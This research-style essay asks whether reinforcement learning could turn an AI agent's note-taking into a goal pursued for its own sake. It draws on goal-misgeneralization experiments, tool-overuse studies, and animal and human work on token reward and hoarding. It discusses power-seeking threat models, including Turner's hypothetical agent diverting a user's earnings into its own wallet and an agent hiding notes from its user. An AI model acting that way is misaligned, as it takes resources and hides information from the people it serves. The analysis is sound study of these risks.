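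## From useful in many tasks to wanted for itself

Turner's argument about power has six premises, and each has a counterpart for records.

| Turner's premise about power | The counterpart for records | Does the change help the argument? |
|---|---|---|
| People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably | The same | No difference |
| Doing so will reinforce and generalize behavior that completes tasks reliably | The same | No difference |
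| Many tasks involve seeking power | Many tasks involve keeping records | Yes for tasks that outlast the context, no for shorter ones |
| The AI will complete these tasks by seeking power | The agent will complete them by writing records | Yes, because developers supply the tools and often ask for notes |
| Training will repeatedly reinforce the AI for seeking power | Training will repeatedly reinforce the agent for writing records | Yes, because experiments have shown it |
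| The reinforced circuits will probably prioritize power for the AI's own sake | The reinforced circuits will probably prioritize records for their own sake | No, because training can include tasks where records are clearly useless |

The middle premises are better supported for records than for power. When Luo and colleagues rewarded agents only for finished tasks, the agents' voluntary use of files more than doubled. For power, Turner offers an invented story about an agent that negotiates too aggressively and moves some of the money it earns for its user into its own Bitcoin wallet.

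The last premise is weaker for records. Most tasks go at least as well with more money or computing power, so in training, an agent that wants power rarely acts differently from one that wants to finish the task. But an agent that wants to keep records can act differently on a 60-step job without a reset, because an agent that only wants to finish the repair has no reason to create notes.md.

Turner's last premise also combines two claims. Seeking power "for the AI's own sake" can mean that the AI benefits instead of the user, or that the AI wants power as an end in itself. An AI could keep money for itself only to buy something else. An agent could hide its notes from the user because they help it in later tasks, and the notes would still have only instrumental value. The argument about records depends on the second meaning.

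The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help with many goals, let alone pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Turner's argument partly avoids this objection, because Turner's agent seeks power as a result of training that strengthened its past power-seeking, whether or not it has concluded that power is useful. But training also strengthens other behavior, such as finishing on time, which could limit how far the agent goes to gain power.

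### Is a broad habit enough?

Gwern's reply that this is just an ordinary instrumental drive also applies to Turner's two predictions. Turner expects AI agents to be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and to seek power in unfamiliar situations in ways that don't belong to any larger plan. Gwern thinks both are already true of any flexible agent, since it relies on useful rules of thumb and often can't say what a particular precaution is for.

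Turner answered that the agent as a whole simply seeks power. Gwern said he did not understand this answer, and the exchange ended there. Another commenter took a middle position, suggesting that if seeking power has worked in very many tasks, the agent may seek too much of it where another strategy would be better.

For records, this would mean that the agent writes more than the task justifies. But a note can be worth writing even if it will probably go unread. Suppose the agent in the running example doesn't know whether a reset is coming. With the earlier figures, writing notes.md is worthwhile whenever the chance of a reset is above one in 15. If the chance is one in ten, the best policy is to write the file every time, even though nine out of ten files will go unread. Gwern's comparison with insurance fits these files. The agent would show a bias towards records only if it still wrote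 the file when it had good reason to think the chance was well below one in 15.

### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues produced a small example of an agent that keeps pursuing a means after it stops being useful. Their agent moves through a maze of keys and chests and earns reward only for opening chests. It picks up any key it reaches, and reaching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

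Suppose a training maze has three keys and six chests. Each key opens one chest, so an agent should collect every key. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, three keys are worthless. The trained agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those too.

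Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The reward was correct throughout, so the conflation theorem does not apply. They suggest that the agent may have learned this goal because it correlated with reward in training and the agent could achieve it more often. More generally, they expect agents to learn substitute goals that depend on simpler features than the real goal does.

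This explanation only partly fits note-taking. The correlation is weaker because each extra key in the training mazes opened another chest, while a second or third note usually adds much less than the first. An agent trained on the running example could learn to make sure notes.md exists, but its training would contain no pattern like "the more notes, the better".

Notes fit the other conditions better. An agent can write a note at almost any step, while the final reward comes once in 200 steps. Checking that a file exists is also easier than predicting whether anyone will need it. Neither fact creates a reward for notes, but both make "have a record" an easier goal for a network to learn, if it learns a goal at all.

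The keys result also does not show that the agent valued keys intrinsically. Nothing suggests that the agent could tell which keys were useless, and a network that just headed for the nearest key would also collect surplus keys. Langosco and colleagues say that other goals could explain the behavior in their experiments. In CoinRun, they needed a further test to show that the policy had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall that its critic rated highly.

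An experiment with shields is a closer parallel, because a shield protects against a threat, as a note protects against a reset. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a grid where it gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but when a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield are destroyed.

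One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, but this agent kept gathering shields afterward at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so its behavior fell between the intended goal and a pure preference for shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced grids without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

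An agent that trains only on jobs with context resets is in a similar position to the agent with 25-step episodes. Training rewarded it for the repair and never for notes.md, but it has never had a job without a reset.

### How much contrary training is needed

The obvious remedy is to include training tasks in which the means is useless. In CoinRun, the trained agent ran to the end of the level and ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

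In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a simpler version of the keys-and-chests task. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, and the rest had ten keys and three chests. They varied the share of these key-rich levels from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, agents overvalued keys until about 10% of the levels were key-rich. In another task, a mouse had to learn to go to the cheese and not to the dish it usually came on, and it was enough for the two to be apart in 1% of the levels.

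Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that rare exceptions may not be enough to rule out a substitute goal. They scale the reward so that each level is worth between 0 and 1. If the true goal and the substitute reward different behavior in only 1% of levels, an agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average could therefore stop at this agent. The theorem shows that such an agent exists, but not that training will find it.

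For notes, the reward lost per mistake matters as much as the number of exceptions. An agent that always missed moved coins would lose the whole reward on those levels, or 2% of its average reward if 2% of coins were moved. An agent that writes a needless notes.md on a short job loses only 0.02, and it would lose that much on average only if every training task were short. A small share of short jobs may therefore do much less to correct needless notes than the moved coins did in CoinRun.

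As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having a program choose training levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below the best possible. This shortfall is called regret. An agent that collects surplus keys has high regret on levels with few chests, so the program selects more of those levels. In theory, if training brings the highest regret on any level to within a small amount ε of its minimum, the agent's average reward after release is also within ε of the best, whatever mixture of levels it gets.

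In the experiments, the strongest version of this method calculated the best possible reward for each level exactly. It was robust in keys and chests at every share of key-rich levels above zero. A version that estimated that reward from the best result so far did worse than standard training. Where chests are scarce, agents rarely open many by luck, so the program underestimated how much better they could do.

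Regret-based training might do little to reduce needless notes. The regret from an unnecessary notes.md is 0.02, or zero if the job has steps to spare, so the program would mostly choose tasks where the agent makes larger mistakes. An agent that wrote the file every time could still satisfy the guarantee with ε at 0.02. To remove the behavior, developers would have to increase the regret from writing an unnecessary file.

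### A useless key in front of a language model

The agents in these experiments learned about keys, coins and shields only from their training tasks, whereas a language model also learns about keys from text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid to a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time, with no further training.

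In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts. About 3% of its moves were suboptimal, and 75% of those went towards the key.

They also tried a grid with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key.

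These figures suggest a mild attraction to keys. The model picks up a key automatically when it enters the key's square, so a pickup can be accidental. Some wrong moves would lead towards the key by chance, and a model with no attraction to keys would still take that route about half the time.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the task in the prompt may conflict with associations from training, such as the one between keys and progress in games. This competes with the explanation for the maze agents, which collected too many keys because collecting them had led to reward. Nobody rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for picking up keys in these grids. However, the experiment does not show which stage of the model's earlier training was responsible, so it cannot exclude reinforcement in some other task.

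Thorstad argues that broad training makes this kind of mistake less likely. He accepts that a simple agent may acquire an intrinsic goal of collecting keys, but says that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. GPT-4o did so when he asked. GPT-OSS-20B's behavior partly supports him. It left the useless key alone in 83% of attempts, but not in the other 17%, which suggests that being able to explain a mistake does not always prevent it. Asking a model about a strategy is also a weaker test than giving it a task.

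### What human text may already teach

Language models might likewise have learned from human text to value records before any reinforcement learning. Programming guides recommend documentation, scientists are taught to keep lab notebooks, and historians mourn lost archives. A model that continues such text well has to represent records as things that careful people make and protect. When it later works as an agent, it may write notes.md partly because a careful engineer would do so in that situation.

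Models also learn from text that discourages record-keeping, such as programmers' complaints about outdated documentation and advice to throw things away. Training on both kinds of text does not make models write notes everywhere. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote none in the MEMENTO experiment.

A preference from text could still affect what reinforcement learning produces later. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small maze agents in two stages, for example to reach a diamond and then a cross. They then tested the agents in mazes with two objects, most of which the agents had not trained on, and recorded which object each agent reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

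The agents kept their preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents came to value that feature more. They also valued the second goal's new feature much less than they would have without the shared one.

A model might pick up some preference for documenting things from human text, then train on long jobs where documenting helps. By analogy with the maze experiment, the reward could strengthen that preference and make the model less likely to develop a narrower one, such as a preference for recording only what it will need after a reset. The analogy is loose because both stages of that experiment used rewards, whereas pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and because the maze agents were small networks that worked from images.

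Needless behavior can also come from examples alone, without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which evaluating an expression required getting the values of two unknown variables from the user. When they then gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" before answering. An agent whose instructions contain ten examples of saving a note before starting work could similarly save one when there is nothing to record.

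### Needless tool calls after reinforcement learning

The closest evidence that rewarding language models for outcomes encourages needless actions comes from their searches and calculations. Unlike memory writes, these actions return results immediately, but both receive reward in the same way.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an agent on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web searches, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running Python code. They put an irrelevant tag, WEB_INDEX_742, in front of every factual question. After training, they put the same tag in front of easy mathematics problems from another collection. The rate of web searches on these problems was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it.

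This looks like a habit. An agent that wanted search results for their own sake would have searched without the tag too. Similarly, an agent that has always taken notes under Anthropic's instruction to assume interruption might write notes.md on a short job because the instruction is there, and write nothing when it isn't.

When the researchers tagged the mathematics problems to suggest Python, the tags had little effect. They point out that the agent had improved greatly on factual questions during training but hardly at all on mathematics, so it may form this kind of habit only with a tool it has learned to use well. If so, agents that become good at using notes would be more likely to write needless ones.

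The meaning of the tag also mattered. When the researchers put tags that suggested code before the factual questions, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. Reinforcement evidently linked a tag to searching much more easily when the tag already suggested a search. The explanations from human text and from reinforcement can therefore both be right, with associations from text determining which habits the reward builds most easily.

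Agents also overuse tools without a misleading tag. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) compared four models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools with six ordinary open models. On problems the models could usually solve unaided, the trained models averaged 1.42 tool calls and the ordinary ones 0.86. On hard problems the averages were 1.57 and 0.93, so neither group adjusted much to the difficulty. The comparison is rough because the groups contained different models, and one of the trained models averaged only 0.21 calls on the easy problems.

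Ordinary models overuse tools as well, so reinforcement learning for tool use can't be the only cause. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks without extra training. One explanation, given in the title, is that models have the information about whether they need a tool but fail to act on it. Zeng and colleagues propose instead that models misjudge their own knowledge. Misjudging the need for a tool is an instrumental error, and habit is the simplest explanation for an agent that has the information but calls the tool anyway. Neither account requires the agent to want the tool's output for its own sake.

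### What works against the step

Lowering the reward for needless tool calls seems to be the most effective way to reduce them. Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every call that another language model judged unnecessary. The rate of web searches on problems tagged as easy fell to 0.2%, and accuracy did not fall. Zeng and colleagues rewarded efficiency along with correct answers, which reduced tool calls by 66.7% in a smaller model and 60.7% in a larger one without lowering accuracy.

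A penalty of 0.5 would also change the calculation for notes. If 4% of an agent's tasks were short and it wrote a needless notes.md on each of those, it would lose about 2% of its average reward. Without the penalty, it would lose that much only if all its tasks were short.

The penalty has to apply only to needless actions. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, instructions that discouraged tool use also reduced calls on hard tasks, where models needed them. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) therefore describes a reward that discourages tool use mainly on questions the model can answer without tools. Across nine sets of test questions, the reward reduced unnecessary calls and improved accuracy. A flat penalty per note would also discourage useful notes, because an agent that often failed to read its notes might stop writing them before it learned how useful they could be.

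A language model can also reason each time about whether it needs a note, but training maintains this reasoning only if it increases reward. If every training job has a reset, an agent that always writes gets as much reward as one that reasons first. Reasoning also has mixed effects in practice. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* found that it reduced some unnecessary calls on easy tasks, but Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because the model described the calls it meant to make and never made them.

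### Where the step is more and less likely

Surplus record-keeping is most likely in an agent that trained almost entirely on tasks too long to fit in its context, with no penalty for writing and a benefit from each extra record. Instructions and examples that always call for notes would increase it, as would a preference for record-keeping already learned from human text. It is least likely if many training tasks are short, the agent can tell which ones they are, and needless notes noticeably reduce the reward.

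These conditions could produce only a habit. For records to become an end, the agent would probably also need practice in keeping them by many different means. The usual folder might be read-only in one task, a clean-up command might threaten notes.md in another, and the disk might be full in a third. No fixed action works in all three, but an agent that aims to have a record and looks for a way to get one will often succeed. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization in general requires training varied enough to give the agent robust abilities, because otherwise the agent tends to memorize simple action sequences that fail when the situation changes.

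Variety in training can therefore encourage or discourage an attachment to records. Varied obstacles teach an agent to pursue records flexibly, but if records are useful in only some tasks, the agent also learns when to stop. An attachment is most plausible where training has many obstacles and no tasks in which records are pointless. Even then, an agent that kept records only to finish its tasks would earn just as much reward, so the reward would not favour the attachment.

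## How people and animals come to want what was first only useful

People sometimes start to want a thing because it is useful and keep wanting it after it stops being useful. The usual example is money, which, like a record, is worth nothing until somebody uses it.

### From means to end

In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argued that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" and is worth only what it can buy. But people associate it with the things it buys, and some come to desire it for itself. Mill noticed that they often want to possess money more than to use it, and that this desire can grow while their desires for other things fade.

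Mill was defending the view that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he added that for such people money has become part of their happiness. G. E. Moore replied in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that this contradicts Mill's argument that pleasure is the only thing people desire. Moore's objection counts against Mill's theory of value but not against his observation about money. The bigger problem here is that association explains too little, since everyone who uses money associates it with what it buys, yet few people become misers.

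The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, extended the idea to adult motives in general. He held that a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then continue without it. In one of his examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. In another, a miser who perhaps learned thrift in hard times becomes more miserly after the hardship ends. Both examples could have other explanations. The sailor, for instance, may have liked the sea from the start.

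Allport also cited experiments on rats. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it after eating their fill. Others kept taking a long path to a goal for a time, though they had learned a shorter one. In another experiment, a researcher twice put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears. A month after the experiment began, the ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats still cleaned them much more than other rats did. In all three cases, the behaviour outlasted its original cause. Habit explains these results at least as well as a new goal does, because nothing suggests that the rats would have looked for another way to clean their ears if the usual one had been blocked.

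William McDougall, another psychologist, had already objected to ideas of this kind. If practising a means turns it into a motive, he argued, walking and dressing should be among people's strongest motives. Allport accepted that this defeated the simple version of the claim, but answered that a skill motivates people only while they are still perfecting it. People are eager to drive while they are learning, for example, but once experienced they drive to get somewhere. Science, art and religion can hold a person's interest for life because nobody ever completes them.

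Another objection to Allport's account is that it names the change without explaining it. Calling the miser's thrift functionally autonomous means that it has outlived its origin, but doesn't explain why his equally poor neighbour spent freely once times improved. Allport's answer to McDougall offers a partial explanation, because it predicts that the motives that last will be those that can never be completed. This answer relies on people feeling tension about unfinished work. Allport had some evidence for that, since people remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones and return to them even against opposition.

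By this standard, an agent that writes notes.md with probability 0.95 whenever it finds a bug is like the experienced driver, because the action is automatic and serves the repair. An archive that an agent can always improve is closer to Allport's lasting interests. But language-model training has no obvious counterpart to human discomfort about unfinished work, except that the final reward is higher when the agent finishes its task, which here is the repair.

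### Working for poker chips

Psychologists later studied a simpler way for a useful thing to gain value. A conditioned reinforcer is something that strengthens behaviour because it has accompanied an earlier reward. *A Review of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement* (Kelleher and Gollub, 1962) discusses such reinforcers in terms of chains of stimuli and responses. For example, an animal works for a token and then exchanges it at a machine for food, which keeps the animal repeating the whole sequence.

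In the 1930s, John Wolfe taught six young chimpanzees to put white poker chips into a machine that delivered one grape per chip. Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular retelling, says the animals had previously found the chips less interesting than toys. Once the chips bought grapes, the chimpanzees worked as readily for chips as for grapes, and lifted very heavy weights to earn chips. They did no work for brass slugs, which fitted the slot but bought nothing. In 1937, John Cowles published further experiments that used food tokens as incentives for learning. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite both men's work as evidence that chimpanzees respond similarly to a token and to the food it stands for.

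The animals' interest in a chip depended on what they wanted to buy at the time. When Wolfe introduced red chips that bought water, thirsty animals chose them over the chips that bought grapes. A yellow chip bought a ride back to the home cage on the experimenter's shoulders. A chimpanzee named Bula was buying grapes when the experimenter put a white rat on the floor beside her. She edged around the rat, took a yellow chip and put it in the slot by the door. An animal that valued chips for themselves would have had less reason to switch colours.

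Some of the chimpanzees accumulated chips. Velt stopped working if he had to wait an hour to spend his earnings, but Moos and Bimba kept working even when they could not spend anything until the next day. In one ten-minute session, Moos earned 185 chips by lifting an 18-pound handle. When the experimenter gave him 30 chips at the start, he lifted it only 13 times, and repeated tests showed the same pattern. Wolfe concluded that the animals became less willing to work as their savings grew.

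Moos's desire for chips seems to have had a limit, but Wolfe's explanation only partly fits the figures. If 30 chips were enough to make Moos almost stop, he should have almost stopped soon after earning his first 30 in the other session, but he went on to earn 185. Perhaps chips he already had at the start affected him more than chips he had just brushed onto the floor. Either way, the number he collected was not a simple measure of how many he wanted.

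Researchers have since repeated the basic result in other species. Allen and Kupfer (2023), in *Token Reinforcement*, describe rats that pressed levers for marbles and pigeons that pecked keys to light small lamps. The animals could then exchange these tokens for food or water. Pigeons save more tokens before an exchange when the exchange takes more pecks to reach, and fewer when each token takes more pecks to earn. They adjust their saving to the effort required, as they should if saving is a means to a reward. Hackenberg (2009), in *Token Reinforcement*, reviewed this research and emphasised how much token systems have in common with other reward arrangements.

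In *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014), six pigeons could exchange tokens for food on one side of a chamber and water on the other. A token that can be exchanged for either is still useful when the bird is full but thirsty. Money is an extreme case, since a person rarely runs out of things to buy. Notes also help with many kinds of task, so an agent that keeps writing them after one task no longer needs them may simply be treating them as useful for the next.

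### When tokens stop paying

Extinction is the weakening of a learned response after the reward that supported it stops. If a person or animal stops wanting something once it is no longer useful, the want depended on that usefulness all along.

When Wolfe's experimenter first threw chips and brass slugs on the floor together, the chimpanzees seized both with equal eagerness. Within a few days, even the slowest learner could tell them apart, and three females who scrambled for the chips never touched the slugs. The chimpanzees had never been able to exchange the slugs for anything, so this shows how quickly a general eagerness for tokens can narrow to the ones that work. It is less direct evidence of what happens when a token loses its value.

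In the 1960s, Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin gave long-term psychiatric patients tokens for activities such as self-care and work, and the patients exchanged the tokens for things they wanted. Most patients did much more of the activities that earned tokens. Allen and Kupfer report that the researchers then tested conditions with no tokens or with unpaired tokens, and found that the behaviour still depended on the token arrangement.

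The behaviour of a capuchin monkey named Trader is harder to explain. Natural History describes him giving a psychologist white chips for banana, blue for peanuts, red for orange and green for bread. He would not eat bread, but he still occasionally handed over green chips. He sometimes offered yellow chips, which bought nothing, usually after eating a lot of his favourite food. The magazine half-jokingly suggests that he enjoyed making a deal. But Trader had earlier learned to trade sticks and straw for treats from zoo visitors, so offering things to people may have been a habit, and he lost almost nothing by each offer.

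How a behavior ends can also show whether an animal valued something for itself. A chimpanzee that stops collecting chips as soon as it sees someone unplug the grape machine wanted them only for the grapes. If it slows down over many attempts that bring no grapes, the chips had gained some value of their own, but needed occasional grapes to keep it. Allport's independent motive would continue indefinitely, even to the animal's disadvantage, in an animal still able to learn. Allport says that an ordinary conditioned reflex dies out without occasional reward. His exceptions are mostly human, such as a lifelong phobia that begins with a single accident.

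A simple learning rule shows how gradual extinction works:

```
V ← V + α·(R − V)
```

V is the learned value of a token, R is the reward that follows it, and α is the learning rate. Suppose V starts at 1, α is 0.1, and the token stops bringing any reward, so R is 0. V then falls to 0.35 after 10 unrewarded exchanges, 0.12 after 20 and 0.005 after 50. During the first few exchanges, the animal still behaves as if the token were valuable, so a researcher who runs only a short test could easily mistake a fading conditioned reinforcer for an independent want. If α is 0, V stays at 1.

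### More chocolate than people could eat

In *Overearning* (2013), Christopher Hsee and colleagues tested whether people keep earning beyond what they can use. This is hard to judge in ordinary life because, as Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard* explains, a person may be saving for retirement, emergencies or heirs. The researchers therefore designed a task without those reasons to save.

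Association for Psychological Science's *The Retirement Game* describes an experiment with two five-minute phases. In the first, participants wore headphones and could either listen to piano music or interrupt it with a grating noise that earned them chocolates. High earners received one chocolate for every 20 noises and low earners one for every 120. In the second phase, they could eat what they had earned. According to Hazlitt's *Why People Work For Rewards They’ll Never Get to Enjoy*, participants were told to leave any uneaten chocolate behind and to make being as happy as possible their only goal.

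High earners earned an average of 10.74 chocolates and ate 4.26, according to The Dish's *Why Work Without Reward?* (2014). To earn the surplus of about 6.5 chocolates, each of them listened to roughly 130 unnecessary noises. They do not seem to have overestimated their appetites, since they had predicted eating 3.75 chocolates, according to a summary of the study in the forum thread *Mindless accumulation*.

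Hsee and colleagues attribute the surplus to "mindless accumulation", a tendency to work until tired rather than stop when one has enough. A further experiment supports this explanation. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that when some participants reached 12 chocolates, they learned that they could earn no more but could still listen to the noise. They earned less, chose the noise less often and rated themselves happier than participants without a limit.

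Many of these participants kept earning chocolate even though they knew they would lose whatever they couldn't eat, which comes close to knowingly pursuing something useless. But they gave no sign of wanting a pile of chocolate for its own sake. They left it on the table, and people whose earnings had a limit were happier. So a person who has all the information needed to see that something is useless can still accumulate it out of a routine they haven't stopped to question. An agent that kept adding notes after writing down that nobody would read them could also be following an unquestioned routine.

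This evidence is limited because the sessions lasted minutes and all the results come from one research team. Aubrey Daniels International, a consultancy, considers the design too flawed and too narrow to support conclusions about earning in general, in *Overearning another reason not to believe everything you read in the newspapers*. A participant unsure of their appetite might also sensibly earn one or two spare chocolates, though hardly six.

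### Money as a tool and as a drug

Psychologists Stephen Lea and Paul Webley proposed two explanations in *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006) of why people want money so strongly when it has no biological significance of its own. The tool theory is that people want money because it gets them things that do matter biologically, such as food. The drug theory is that money can act on motivation as a psychoactive drug does, by imitating the effect of a natural incentive without its benefit for survival or reproduction.

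They conclude that the tool theory alone cannot explain some facts about money, and that the drug theory can. They suggest that money exploits older human instincts for trading and for playing with objects. A reply, *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), objects that the distinction between tool and drug separates too little to be very useful, since even sex, food and drugs do not fall clearly on either side. The reply adds that the resemblance between problem gamblers and drug addicts is literal, so it needs no metaphor.

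The tool theory fits notes.md in the running example exactly, because the file matters only for the repair. In the drug theory, unlike in Mill or Allport, a person can become attached to a thing because it triggers a preference they already have, without a long period in which the thing is useful. A language model could get such a preference from human text or from a reward model that favours well-kept notes, and surplus notes would then be weak evidence of what credit assignment had done.

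### The file in place of the chip

The token experiments match the training of a note-writing agent fairly closely, although the last two rows of the comparison differ in important ways.

| | Chimpanzee | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Lifts the handle | Writes notes.md at step 20 |
| Token | Poker chip | The file |
| Exchange | Puts the chip in the machine | Reads the file after the reset |
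| Final reward | Grape | 1 if the repair passes its tests |
| What exchange does to the token | Uses it up | Leaves it intact |
| Extinction | Chips stop buying grapes while the animal goes on learning | Notes stop helping while training continues |

In the token experiments, the machine keeps each chip, so a chimpanzee that wants ten grapes has to collect ten chips. An agent can read the same notes.md ten times, so it doesn't need a new record for each use. The experiments therefore give a better reason to expect an agent to value having a record than to expect it to keep producing more records.

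A chip also has a fixed value, while the value of a file depends on its contents. The chimpanzees learned to reject brass slugs by appearance alone, but the agent can't do this with a note that names the wrong file, because the note looks just like a correct one.

Only some training methods have a counterpart to the value a token acquires. When a critic's value estimate rises after the agent writes a file, that rise reinforces the writing before any test has run, much as a chip reinforces lifting the handle before any grape arrives. GRPO has no critic, so the file never acts as a reinforcer during training, even though the agent learns to write it.

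### Extinction when the weights no longer change

A chimpanzee can learn throughout its life, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, which sets α to 0 in the learning rule above. If the agent has a 95% chance of writing notes.md in a certain kind of short job, it has the same chance on the thousandth such job as on the first, even if none of the earlier files were ever read.

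Persistence is weaker evidence for Allport's account in a released agent, whose weights are fixed, than in an animal that can still learn. If a chimpanzee lifted a heavy handle for worthless chips every day for three years, that would be strong evidence for Allport, because the chimpanzee could have learned to stop. A released agent that writes useless notes for three years has had no opportunity to unlearn the behaviour, and a plain habit would last just as long. Fixed weights also cannot reproduce the part of Allport's account in which the miser's attachment strengthens with age.

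The agent can still adapt through its context. If it reads in its instructions that no reset is coming, or finds a folder of notes that nobody has opened, it may stop writing notes without any change to its weights. It could also leave itself a note advising against writing more. Like the chimpanzee that sees someone unplug the machine, the agent has to notice the information and act on it. A later job that begins without that information starts again from the same 95%.

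Developers can make extinction possible again by training further on jobs where notes are useless, but extinction may be slow. In the earlier figures, writing gains 0.28 on long jobs with reliable reading and loses 0.02 on short ones. With a single preference number and small updates, the number of updates needed to move between two probabilities is inversely proportional to the gain or loss. If training on long jobs took 1,000 updates to raise the probability of writing from 0.4 to 0.95, training on short jobs would take about 14,000 to bring it back to 0.4.

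If the short jobs have spare steps, the probability would return to 0.4 only by chance. A critic would learn that the file no longer improves the agent's prospects, and its estimate would stop rising when the agent wrote one. The file would have lost its acquired value as a token, but the agent would keep writing it because doing so never reduced its reward. Continued writing under further training is therefore evidence of an independent want only if each useless write reduces the agent's reward and training has lasted long enough for that reduction to affect its behavior.

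## Hoarding of objects and files, and how far the comparison holds

A person whose house is full of old newspapers seems to want things that stopped being useful long ago. Most of the evidence suggests that this want has causes other than the newspapers' past usefulness, so hoarding gives little support to the argument that training could create a similar want in an agent.

### What hoarding disorder is

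Hoarding disorder became a separate diagnosis in 2013, when the American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5. *A case of digital hoarding* (van Bennekom, Blom and colleagues, 2015) lists the six criteria. The person has persistent difficulty parting with possessions, regardless of their actual value. This comes from a strong urge to save things, distress at discarding them, or both. Possessions fill the home until the person can't use the rooms normally, unless somebody else clears up. The symptoms cause serious distress or interfere with work, social life or safety. Neither a physical illness, such as a brain injury, nor another mental disorder accounts for them.

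Excessive acquisition is common in people with hoarding disorder, although it is not one of the criteria. In *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder*, 52 of the 58 patients with information about acquisition acquired things excessively. Difficulty discarding and excessive acquisition therefore usually occur together in people, whereas an agent would have to learn separately to preserve records and to add new ones.

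Postlethwaite (2018), in *The Emotional Experience of Hoarding Disorder*, combined 12 samples totaling 53,378 people and estimated that 2.5% have hoarding disorder, with a plausible range of 1.7% to 3.6%. A 2026 review covers 49 countries, but it includes few studies that use DSM-5, according to Psychiatric News' *Three in 100 People Will Experience OCD in Their Lifetime*. Its researchers also describe large gaps in the data on disorders related to obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which include hoarding disorder.

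Collectors also own many things they don't use. The psychologist Randy Frost, quoted in Scientific American's *Love of Garbage*, distinguishes hoarding from normal collecting by how far possessions take over the living space and how much the person's life suffers. Someone with 5,000 stamps in albums who can still cook, sleep and pay the bills does not have hoarding disorder. Hoarded objects are often ordinary things such as newspapers, clothes, mail, notes and lists. Psychiatric News' *Hoarding* likewise describes people with the disorder as attached to mostly the same things as everyone else, but to far more of them.

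An agent with 500 unread files on a half-empty disk would therefore be more like a person with a full attic than a person with hoarding disorder, because the files do no harm.

### Fear of forgetting

In *A cognitive-behavioral model of compulsive hoarding* (1996), Frost and Tamara Hartl attributed hoarding to four problems: difficulty processing information, problems with emotional attachment, avoidance, and mistaken beliefs about possessions. Several of these involve memory. Suppose a man finds a ten-year-old newspaper with an article about heart disease. He doubts he will remember the article and thinks forgetting it could be disastrous, so he keeps the paper. He leaves it on the table because he fears forgetting anything he can't see. Deciding what to do with each paper he keeps is unpleasant, so he puts it off and the papers accumulate.

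This is the part of the model closest to an agent that is about to lose its context. *Actual and perceived memory deficits in individuals with compulsive hoarding* (Hartl, 2002) tested whether people who hoard really have poor memories. It compared how well 22 people with severe symptoms and 24 similar people without them remembered a complex drawing and a list of words. The people who hoarded recalled less of both after a delay. They were also less confident in their memories, expected worse consequences from forgetting, and wanted more strongly to keep possessions in sight.

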